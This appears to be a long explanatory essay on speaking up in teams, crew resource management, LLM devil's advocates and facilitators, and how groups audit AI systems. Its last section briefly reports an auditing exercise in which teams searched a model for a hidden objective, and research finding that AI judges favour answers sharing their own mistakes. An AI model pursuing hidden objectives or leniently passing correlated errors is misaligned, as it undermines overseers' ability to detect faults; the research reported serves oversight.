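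If this account is right, the challenges failed at the last step, when people had to say what they knew and get the captain to hear it. The investigation supports some of the background, including the faulty identification system and the reduced radar coverage during the helicopter landing, but press accounts of it do not confirm that these three people had identified the fighter. Eyer also argues that the navy habitually makes captains take the blame for wider failures, so he had a reason to stress what others had left undone. Still, the second operator in his account illustrates a problem that courses in speaking up cannot solve. Someone who sends a warning through a computer may wrongly assume that the captain knows about it.

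The captain handed over command on 30 January 2025, almost two years after taking it. Air Force Times says the navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says his standard two-year tour had ended. The navy says it held all the operators involved accountable but has not said how. Other crews therefore cannot tell whether it punished anyone for staying silent, or only for firing.

How forcefully someone speaks also doesn't show whether they are right. On USS Vincennes, the information coordinator was the most insistent person and became an informal leader, but was wrong. If a captain gives way to whoever shouts loudest, that person's authority simply replaces the captain's. A shouted "abort" differs from a shouted "it's descending" because it can give the crew a few seconds to check.

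### When the machine takes a side

When people of different rank disagree, a machine's output can support either side. Before the Überlingen collision, the collision-avoidance system's instructions supported the copilot against the instructor, but the rules did not clearly give those instructions priority over the controller's. International rules were later changed to require crews to follow the system even when a controller says otherwise. A copilot in the same position can now cite a rule instead of having to win an argument with the most senior pilot in the company. The drawback is that crews must also follow the system on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

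On Gettysburg, by contrast, the displays showed no friendly reply, so a sailor who thought the contact was an American fighter would have had to contradict both the captain and the equipment. A junior sailor can mistake these for two independent sources when the captain has formed his view from the same display.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest that a single ally can make people much less likely to conform. Participants judging the length of lines often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer, but they did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. The members of Asch's groups were equals, though, and the ally was human. An AI system that agrees with a junior team member might provide the same support, or a senior member might dismiss them both.

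There is better evidence that inexperienced people defer more to machines. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct 46% of the time and the least experienced only 20%. So if a senior colleague agrees with a wrong AI suggestion, a junior may stay silent because they agree too, and would have no objection to raise even if encouraged to speak up.

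The radiologists worked alone, so the experiment did not test what happens when a superior is in the room. Chiang's groups cited the AI to back up views they already held, but their members had no ranks. No published experiment seems to combine real differences in rank with machine advice that supports the junior or the senior at random. One could adapt the anaesthesia simulations by having a monitor display advice that supports the consultant's wrong order in some runs and the trainee's objection in others, and no advice in the rest. A fellow trainee would have to give the wrong order in half of the runs to separate the effect of rank from ordinary reluctance to disagree.

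## What crew resource management teaches and what it achieves

Since about 1980, airlines have used crew resource management (CRM) training to try to stop crews from staying silent and ignoring warnings. It teaches them to share information, monitor one another and speak up. Hospitals and armed forces have adopted versions of it. Trainees mostly like the courses and work together better soon afterwards. But nobody has shown how many accidents the training prevents, and trained crews still let most small errors pass.

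### From "charm school" to error management

In 1979, NASA held a workshop for airlines on research that traced most of the human error in crashes to poor communication, decisions and leadership. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm describe the training that followed in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. United Airlines started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981 and modelled it on a course for business managers. The programme aimed to correct individual faults, such as captains' failure to listen and juniors' lack of assertiveness. Courses of this kind taught pilots little about what to do in a cockpit, and some pilots called them "charm school". In one popular exercise, pilots ranked the supplies they would need to survive on the Moon.

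Later courses, such as Delta's, treated the crew as a group and taught it how to brief, make decisions and handle stress. In the early 1990s, airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics, because safety depends on them too. Helmreich and colleagues suspect that this diluted the training's original purpose. From 1990, the FAA offered airlines more freedom in designing their training if they built CRM into technical lessons and simulator flights. Several airlines also wrote CRM behaviours into their checklists, so that crews would follow the basics in unusual situations.

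When researchers asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it made them work together better. Few mentioned errors, so Helmreich and colleagues proposed teaching CRM as error management. Everyone makes mistakes, and a crew has three chances to deal with each one: avoid it, catch it before it takes effect, or limit the damage. For example, a careful briefing can keep a pilot from entering a wrong waypoint into the flight computer, a cross-check can catch the error before the computer acts on it, and watching the aircraft's position can reveal it before the aircraft reaches high ground.

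This approach works only if airlines stop punishing honest mistakes, because pilots will otherwise hide them. It may also help junior crew members speak up, because correcting a captain becomes a routine part of the job.

### Using the techniques on a doubtful recommendation

Suppose an airliner has to land early because a passenger has fallen seriously ill. A planning tool recommends the nearest airport and shows that the runway is long enough. But the tool is using a weather report from before it began to snow there.

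The crew's defence starts with the briefing before take-off, which should state the plan and what would change it. The captain might say that the tool does not always have the latest runway conditions, and that the crew will calculate the landing distance themselves if there is snow or ice. Agreeing on this early helps because nobody is yet attached to an answer, and because the first officer can later point to the agreed rule instead of a personal doubt.

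The crew also needs defined monitoring duties. While the captain flies, the first officer should compare the tool's recommendation with the airport's latest report, which in this case mentions snow. An instruction to "check it" is too vague, because the first officer could reread the tool's own summary and find nothing wrong.

The first officer now calls out that there is snow on the runway and that the tool's weather is an hour old. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain in the NASA paper *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that in closed-loop communication, a message counts as delivered only when the receiver has given feedback. The first officer can't tell what got through if the captain says "okay", but knows if the captain repeats "snow, old weather".

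Suppose the captain is busy and replies that the tool allows for snow. Graded assertion gives a junior crew member a series of steps between hinting and taking over. One version is PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The first officer probes by asking whether the landing distance includes the snow, then alerts the captain that the aircraft needs 2,600 metres and the runway has 2,400. If that fails, the first officer challenges the plan by saying that it is unsafe and naming another airport. The emergency step is an order to stop the approach. The flight engineer at Tenerife went no further than asking a question. But going through all four steps takes time, so someone who sees a collision coming should start with the last one.

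Once the captain agrees, the crew uses a routine that NASA's paper calls "verbalize, verify, monitor". The captain says the new destination aloud before entering it, the first officer confirms that it matches the plan, and both watch the aircraft turn. This protects the crew from making a new error while correcting the old one.

In the debrief after landing, the pilots work out when each of them first had the information and why it took so long to affect the decision. They also report the outdated weather data to the airline, because the tool could mislead the next crew too.

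These steps also guard against rejecting a correct recommendation. The first officer tested the crew's doubt with a calculation. If it had shown that the aircraft needed only 2,200 metres, the crew would have landed at the nearest airport and the patient would have reached hospital sooner. But these steps work only if somebody knows which fact to check, and the Patriot crews of 2003 did not.

### What evaluations have found

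Researchers judge training at several levels, from whether trainees liked it to whether the organisation became safer. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed evaluations of CRM in 2001. A follow-up, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), examined 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil and other fields. Trainees generally reacted well, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the 2006 review could not establish whether organisations had become safer.

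*A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies from acute hospital care. It reports most results as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts each d into the share of untrained people the average trained person would outperform, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

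| Level | Result | Untrained people outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 4.25 out of 5 | – |
| Attitudes | d = 0.22 | 59% |
| Knowledge | d = 1.05 | 85% |
| Behaviour | d = 1.25 | 89% |
| Patient outcomes | Too little evidence | – |

An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, led by Paul O'Connor and published in 2008, found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Both analyses found that behaviour improves, but their results for attitudes differ.

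The behaviour figure probably overstates what happens on ordinary flights. Helmreich and colleagues note that a crew can coordinate well while an examiner is watching and then not bother on a normal flight. They put more trust in audits, in which observers ride along with nothing at stake for the crew. These audits found better behaviour after training that included simulator practice and refresher courses.

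The effects can also fade. Several years after the first course, pilots' acceptance of basic CRM ideas had slipped at two large American airlines, despite refresher training. Every airline has a few pilots who reject CRM altogether, and remedial training has done little to change them.

Accidents are too rare for accident rates to settle whether the training makes flying safer. Suppose untrained crews have one accident per million flights and training halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 45 million flights by trained crews and as many by untrained ones. An airline with half a million flights a year would take 90 years to supply either group. Airlines also introduced better aircraft and warning systems in the same decades as the training, and few large airlines still have untrained crews to compare.

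Reports of less serious incidents are more common. American Airlines received nearly 6,000 in two years under a confidential scheme. But pilots submit these reports voluntarily, so a rise could mean that crews are making more errors or that they are more willing to admit them.

### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied how well crews check one another after decades of such training. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews on 60 ordinary flights at three major airlines and noted every departure from procedure. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight. That is probably well under 1% of the opportunities to depart from procedure, since a single flight involves hundreds of actions and checks. But the crews corrected only 18% of the departures he recorded.

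| Departure from procedure | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required verification | 113 | 1 |
| Made a call-out late or not at all | 211 | 12 |
| Set up an aircraft system wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Coordinated poorly with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Made an error on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |

Crews caught many of the errors that had visible effects but hardly ever caught lapses in checking, which usually have no visible effect.

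The most common lapse involved a call meant to back up the automation. A pilot should announce when the aircraft comes within 1,000 feet of its assigned altitude, before an automatic chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often speaking only after the chime. A pilot who waits for the chime is no longer an independent check, because if somebody has set the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound and the pilot may say nothing either.

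In 43 cases, pilots answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said that it was set correctly when it was not. Some of them may have looked and seen the setting they expected. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a wrongly set pressurisation control during their preparations and again on two checklists. A horn then warned them that the cabin was losing pressure. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the same horn is also the take-off warning, which crews hear in tests before every flight. The pilots apparently mistook one warning for the other. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

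Rank still mattered on the observed flights. Monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected 12.1% of the captain's. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about more of them. In earlier simulator studies, pilots of both ranks most often explained their silence by saying that the error was too minor to mention. That is a reasonable explanation, because a colleague who corrects every slip is hard to work with, but the habit of staying silent can extend to serious errors. Eight crews landed from approaches that their airline's rules required them to abandon, although all eight got the aircraft under proper control before touchdown.

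The study had no untrained crews for comparison, so its low correction rate does not show that CRM failed. Earlier audits found that crews caught 36% of errors, but those observers probably recorded fewer trivial ones. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations Berman saw had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. Only one observer could ride on each flight, so nobody could check how consistently he counted. The study is still good evidence that airlines cannot assume a second pilot will catch an error just because both pilots have taken the course.

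### The navy's research after Vincennes

The Vincennes shootdown led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Researchers first watched experienced officers in simulators. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that teams mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. Investigators had suspected all three errors on Vincennes, so they were probably not unique to its crew.

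The researchers then designed displays for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the fight. One showed each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so that nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, and the assumptions behind it. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, the officers might have to assume that it carried a weapon. Seeing this assumption listed might prompt them to send a friendly aircraft to look. The list was meant to counter the tendency that investigators called scenario fulfilment by keeping in view the facts that did not fit the assessment.

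Eight expert teams each worked through two scenarios with the new displays and two without. With the displays, they identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early and were more likely to take the required defensive actions in time. They also talked less because they didn't have to ask one another for as much data. That leaves more time to discuss what an aircraft is doing, but teams might not question a display that is wrong.

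These results mostly concern missed threats, while the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite error and attacked a harmless aircraft. Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams fired at the wrong target. The officers rated the list of evidence highly for preventing such mistakes, but they looked at other parts of the display more often. The experiment also could not separate the effects of the display's parts.

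The programme's last experiment combined the displays with team training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a course of about five and a half hours. Officers spent two and a half hours on decision-making exercises at a computer and half an hour learning to recognise good and bad teamwork, such as how well people passed on information and backed one another up. They then practised as a team for two and a half hours.

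Teams spent much of their practice time on debriefs. After a simulated battle, an instructor replayed it, pausing at the difficult moments to show the team what had actually been there. After the next battle, the officer playing the captain led the discussion. Each member had to recall specific moments when the team had worked well or badly, and the team agreed on what to change. This is more demanding than asking whether everyone is happy with how things went. The replay also corrects false memories like those that confused the Vincennes investigation.

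*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) describes the test, in which 96 officers worked in 16 teams and half the teams received the course and the displays. It reports that an earlier analysis found better decisions in those teams. The researchers could not assign teams at random, and because the teams got both remedies together, the comparison cannot show whether the training, the displays or the extra practice made the difference. A good result in a simulator also does not guarantee that the skills will last at sea. The watchstanders who failed to stop USS Gettysburg in 2024, for example, had training and certificates in forceful backup.

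### Treating an automated system as a crew member

CRM courses have covered automation since the early 1990s. They teach pilots to announce and verify each change they make to the flight computer, and to fly by hand when they are too busy to reprogram it. Helmreich and colleagues report that a significant share of pilots observed in line audits did neither.

Shively and colleagues propose designing the automation itself to take part in crew resource management. The pilot would remain in charge. Before a flight, the crew would set up "working agreements" with the system that specify who does what under which conditions. For example, the system might follow a route on its own but need the pilot's approval to continue if it detected a hazard.

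Communication would run both ways. In the example of the sick passenger, the planning tool would show how old its weather report was and how confident it was in its recommendation. The first officer could tell the tool about the snow, or that another airport was closer to a good hospital, and get a new recommendation. This would improve on most warning systems, which a crew can only obey or ignore.

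Assertiveness is harder to carry over to machines. Fear of contradicting a captain doesn't hold a machine back, but it can easily interrupt too often, for instance by proposing a new route whenever the wind shifts. Shively and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for how much risk or cost must be at stake before the machine interrupts. They leave open how it should get the attention of a pilot who isn't listening, whom a human colleague might touch on the shoulder.

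Shively and colleagues give no test results for their design, and comparing the system to a human colleague could backfire. Helmreich and colleagues cite a survey in which pilots from cultures that defer strongly to authority, or strongly prefer fixed rules, questioned automation less when using it. A system that behaves like a confident colleague might invite the same deference elsewhere. Two-way communication may not be enough to prevent this, since the teams with a partly informed AI in Zercher's experiment questioned it at length and still mostly chose badly. Any trial should therefore include both right and wrong recommendations.

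### When reviewers work apart

CRM assumes that a few people share a room, a task and a stretch of time. Many people who review AI output share none of these. They work through a queue alone, at different hours, and may never learn who else has seen a case.

Crews take time to learn to work together, even when they sit side by side. Berman recorded 18.6 deviations per flight among pilots on their first day together, compared with 13.9 among other crews. Reviewers who never meet may never learn to work together this way, because they cannot see whether a colleague is overloaded or clicking through without checking. Standard procedures help strangers cooperate in a cockpit, and written procedures could do the same for a review team. But they would also have to cover the kind of thing a captain explains in a briefing, which for reviewers includes what the model gets wrong and what should make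 them stop.

Closed-loop communication breaks down most easily, because a comment attached to a case looks delivered as soon as the reviewer presses "send", even if nobody has read it. Software can close the loop by holding the output until a named person has responded to the objection. For graded assertion, the software could let reviewers ask a question, object or block the output, and could block the output automatically if a question isn't answered by a deadline.

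The volume of outputs limits how much of this a team can do. If a reviewer sees 400 outputs a day and has doubts about 5% of them, discussing each doubtful one for five minutes would take 100 minutes of both the reviewer's and a colleague's day. A team would have to reserve conversation for cases where an error would be serious, and debrief on a sample. The team does have an advantage over most cockpit crews, because its software can keep every case and verdict for replay, as the TADMUS instructors did.

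Some CRM habits would do harm if reviewers copied them too early. Pilots brief one another and think aloud so that they understand the situation in the same way, which would defeat the purpose of a blind review. Reviewers can learn together in advance how the model fails, but they should discuss a case only if they have reached separate verdicts that differ. They should then use closed-loop communication and graded assertion.

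## Whether an appointed dissenter helps a group use AI advice

If every reviewer accepts an AI's recommendation, the team has no disagreement to discuss, even when the recommendation is wrong. As a defence against groupthink, Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the group favours. The group then hears an objection even if nobody would have volunteered one.

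### Sincere and role-played dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that role-played dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), adapted from one of her books, describes how she tested this with a case about compensation. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some sessions another person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments followed the same script in both conditions, so the only difference was what participants believed about the speaker.

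Participants then listed their thoughts. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that after role-played dissent, they mostly came up with further support for their original view. In a follow-up by the same researchers, participants proposed more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate, even when they knew that the advocate really held the assigned view. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot properly argue with somebody who is pretending.

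Experiments with whole groups had similar results. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less likely to persist with a losing course of action if they had both a devil's advocate and members who already disagreed. A devil's advocate may therefore be better at sustaining disagreement than at creating it.

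None of these experiments involved AI advice, but they suggest that a team should look for people who have reached different verdicts before assigning anyone to object. When nobody disagrees, an assigned objection may be the only one available.

### A language model as devil's advocate

A person who plays devil's advocate may worry about losing the group's acceptance. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to GPT-3.5, which has no standing in the group to lose. Nemeth's objection still applies, because participants knew that the model, shown in the chat as a red skull, was playing a role.

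The 350 participants formed 120 groups, mostly of three, and predicted whether defendants would reoffend, as in the earlier COMPAS experiment. Each person made a private prediction, saw one from an algorithm called RiskComp, discussed the case and then voted. The researchers had left Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences out of RiskComp's training data, so that it would be used on cases unlike those it was trained on. On average, its predictions were correct for 4.5 of the eight defendants each group judged.

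| Devil's advocate | Groups | Result compared with no advocate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| Three short challenges to RiskComp at the start | 28 | Followed correct predictions slightly more often (p = 0.06) |
| Challenges to RiskComp throughout | 28 | More accurate decisions (p = 0.047) |
| Three short challenges to the majority at the start | 23 | No significant difference |
| Challenges to the majority throughout | 17 | No significant difference |

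The interactive versions replied whenever a participant argued for the position under challenge. The interactive version that challenged RiskComp raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, which is probably at most seven percentage points, or about half a case out of eight. This is weak evidence because, with four versions compared against the control group, at least one result this strong would appear by chance in up to about one experiment in six.

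No version of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, although that was its main purpose. The gain in accuracy came mostly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp's training data had covered. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the advocate helped little with other kinds of defendants because it had RiskComp's predictions but no information about what was missing from the training data.

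Most measures of workload did not change, although groups that faced constant challenges to RiskComp wrote about 200 more words. Their members rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than the control group did (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5). Some participants, including one who wrote "Let the devil dance by its own," lost patience when the model's messages were repetitive or included questions about facts that were not in the file.

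An advocate that always objects does so whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so only its reasons can help the group. If the AI is right 90% of the time, nine in ten objections will be to correct advice. The group would then benefit only if objections were more than nine times as likely to make it reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. With RiskComp, which was right on about 56% of cases, a ratio of 1.3 was enough. An advocate that helps with a poor algorithm could therefore make decisions worse with a more accurate one, by leading people to reject correct advice.

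### Groups with one junior member

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tried a similar model in groups where one member had good reason to stay quiet. They divided 48 Korean participants into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The seniors' instructions stressed stability while the junior's stressed bold results, so the junior usually began in a minority of one.

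Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which questioned the emerging consensus about every eight messages. With the AI, juniors' satisfaction rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale for the process and from 4.1 to 5.0 for the decision. Seniors' satisfaction also rose. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without suffering for it, rose from 3.7 to 4.1 among juniors, but with only 12 of them this could easily be chance. One junior liked no longer being the only person with a different opinion.

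In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 96 people in 24 groups. Half of the groups had the same AI counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this, and they could not tell that any of the AI's messages came from the junior because it also kept posting its own counterarguments.

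| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe and less satisfied with it. They may have written more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

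Interviews suggest why. Seniors admitted ignoring messages because they came from an AI. This did the junior no harm when the AI was making its own counterargument, but when it was relaying the junior's view, the junior watched the group dismiss that view and could not defend it without giving up anonymity. One junior had expected the AI to get the opinion more recognition, and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not. Others disliked the AI's formal rewording, or found it hard to make a point at the right moment because the AI spoke only after every eight messages.

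Another explanation, based on Nemeth's findings, is that the relay made a junior's own objection look like it came from a machine whose job was to object, so the seniors may have found it less persuasive than dissent they knew was sincere. A relayed message saying "a member of this team disagrees" might be more persuasive, but with one junior and three seniors, the seniors could easily guess who had sent it.

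The two papers seem to share data. Juniors' average safety score with counterarguments, and its spread, are identical in both, and some interview remarks recur, so the 12 groups in the 2025 paper are probably among the 24 in the later one. The finding about the relay comes from 12 juniors who did not know their seniors. An anonymous channel might still be better than silence in an organisation that punishes open dissent severely.

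These experiments also can't show whether the AI improved decisions, because neither task had a right answer. Across all conditions, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring members to reply to each counterargument before the group votes, so that nobody can ignore it. They also suggest letting juniors edit a relayed message and choose when to send it.

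### Facilitation and consensus

Other researchers have used language models as facilitators, which guide a discussion without opposing anyone. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, ran two studies at Google DeepMind with 879 people in groups of three. In each of three rounds, groups had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities, with different charities each time. The smaller study compared three models, and every round had a facilitator. In the larger study, 675 people held discussions with a model that summarised, with a model that stepped in at signs of trouble such as agreement without reasons, and with no facilitator.

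Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus, measured by the change in Krippendorff's alpha from before the discussion to after it. This statistic shows how closely the three members' allocations matched. The larger study had enough groups to detect a small effect, but there was little room for improvement because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. Participants also had an incentive to agree, because groups with more consensus had more influence on where the $7,200 went.

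This result does not contradict the experiments with devil's advocates. The charity task had no right answer, and a devil's advocate is supposed to disrupt easy agreement. If a good objection leaves a group more divided, that may be progress, but it would count as a failure on this measure.

The facilitators changed what groups decided. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the model that stepped in, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised. Parisi and colleagues think the models gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because it seemed to include everyone, but they did not take turns more equally. In Chiang's experiment, the groups with the best results were the least pleased with their teamwork. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to choose between these tools.

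Results are mixed for tasks with a right answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups did a hidden-profile task, like the choice of pilot in Zercher's experiment. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with GPT-5. In their study, 138 groups of three chose among job candidates. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, but it summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to agree too early. With the model, 57% of groups agreed unanimously on the best candidate, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, compared with 33% of groups without it.

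Some of this gain may come from agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. When the model wrote to members privately, they did not reveal significantly more of the facts about the best candidate that only they held. The experiment did not test the three kinds of help separately, so it cannot show what the devil's advocate contributed. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started out divided. A team is probably harder to correct when its members have all just read the same wrong recommendation and agree with it.

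### What an objection can correct

An AI counterargument can give someone an opening to voice an unspoken doubt. The juniors' comments fit this, but their sense of safety did not clearly improve, and the seniors usually got their way. Asking each member for a private verdict before the discussion is a simpler way to bring out doubts, and it shows that a real person holds them.

Appointing a dissenter seems most useful when the group has the relevant facts but has not considered what they imply. In the reoffending experiment, the model prompted people to consider the whole file and state their assumptions, which may explain the gain in accuracy, if that gain was real.

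A missing fact is harder for a dissenter to fix, because an objection cannot supply information that neither the group nor the model has. It can only prompt someone to share the fact or look it up. A question about altitude could have helped on USS Vincennes, where consoles showed the correct altitude, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no view of the wider airspace to check. An objection is therefore useful when the dissenter names a check that the group can make and says who can make it.

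Using one AI to question another is partly circular, because a group that drops a recommendation after a second model objects may still be relying on a machine, and different models can share errors. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) cites research in which wrong AI explanations often convinced people more than correct ones, and evidence that people conform to a smaller majority when a language model is part of it. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), little is known about how several AI advisers together put pressure on a person. Today's models can probably argue far better than GPT-3.5 did, but that also makes them better at talking a group out of a correct recommendation.

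The circularity matters less when people can check the objection without trusting the model that made it. If the objection is "The recommendation uses last year's scan, and there is a newer one in the file," somebody can open the file and look. With a vaguer objection, such as "This recommendation may be biased," the group has to weigh one model's judgment against another's.

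## How groups of people and AI systems audit other AI systems

Groups that use one AI to question another need to know whether the two models share blind spots, and so do auditors. Auditing an AI system means searching it for faults instead of reviewing its outputs one at a time. Auditors can work in separate teams on the same model, collect reports from many users, or use AI reviewers alongside people.

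### Separate teams and pooled reports

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had four teams look for a hidden objective in the same model without telling them what it was. Four separate attempts give a rough idea of how often a competent team would succeed, whereas a single joint team would have produced only one result, which might have depended on a lucky guess. If the teams have different kinds of access to the model, the results can also suggest which kind matters, although with so few teams, differences in skill could also explain the results.

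When a model has many faults, auditors can use the overlap between separate teams' lists to help estimate how many remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, the model has about 30. The teams have found 25 of these, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy faults, but auditors can't make it from a joint team's single list.

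However, separate teams may all begin with the same obvious tests, and they may all lack an expert that a joint team would have. An organisation could keep the teams apart until each has written down its findings, then have them work together on whatever is still unexplained.

Pooled reports from users cover more situations than a few teams could think of, but they are less independent because users copy each other's tests. In September 2020, Twitter users suspected that the software that cropped photos for previews favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted their own tests, which others copied and varied. Twitter analysed the software the following year, found a bias in that direction, and largely stopped cropping photos automatically.

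People who joined after the first posts already knew what to look for and how to test it. That made the suspicion easier to confirm, but probably also drew attention away from faults nobody had mentioned. A hundred reports of one fault may come from a single discovery. A company that collects such reports could ask users what they have noticed before showing them other people's reports, and direct some users to parts of the system nobody has tried.

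### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

AI reviewers are cheap enough to check everything, but raw agreement between two models is a poor sign that they are right, or even that they are similar. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% by chance, because they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

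similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. If the two models above agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When there are two possible answers and the models are equally accurate, as here, the score equals the correlation ρ in the joint-miss formula. For multiple-choice questions, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that lean 51% and 49% towards the same answer count as nearly alike.

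Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. A judge is less likely to mark an answer wrong if it would have made the same mistake. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

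In a comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The study covered models available by early 2025 and measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, so it could not show whether the trend extends to newer models or to open-ended work.

### How many votes a panel is worth

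An organisation might hope to fix the problem by adding more AI judges. Averaging n independent votes divides their variance by n. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel is only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

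| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Smaller open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Shopping labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

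At the correlation Kohli found, similar judges would provide at most about as much information as 2.6 independent votes, no matter how many were added. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

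Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but the panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, so a panel worth two or three votes can still be useful. A majority vote helps less when one judge is much better than the rest, because the others can outvote it. An organisation needs cases with known answers to find out which judge is best.

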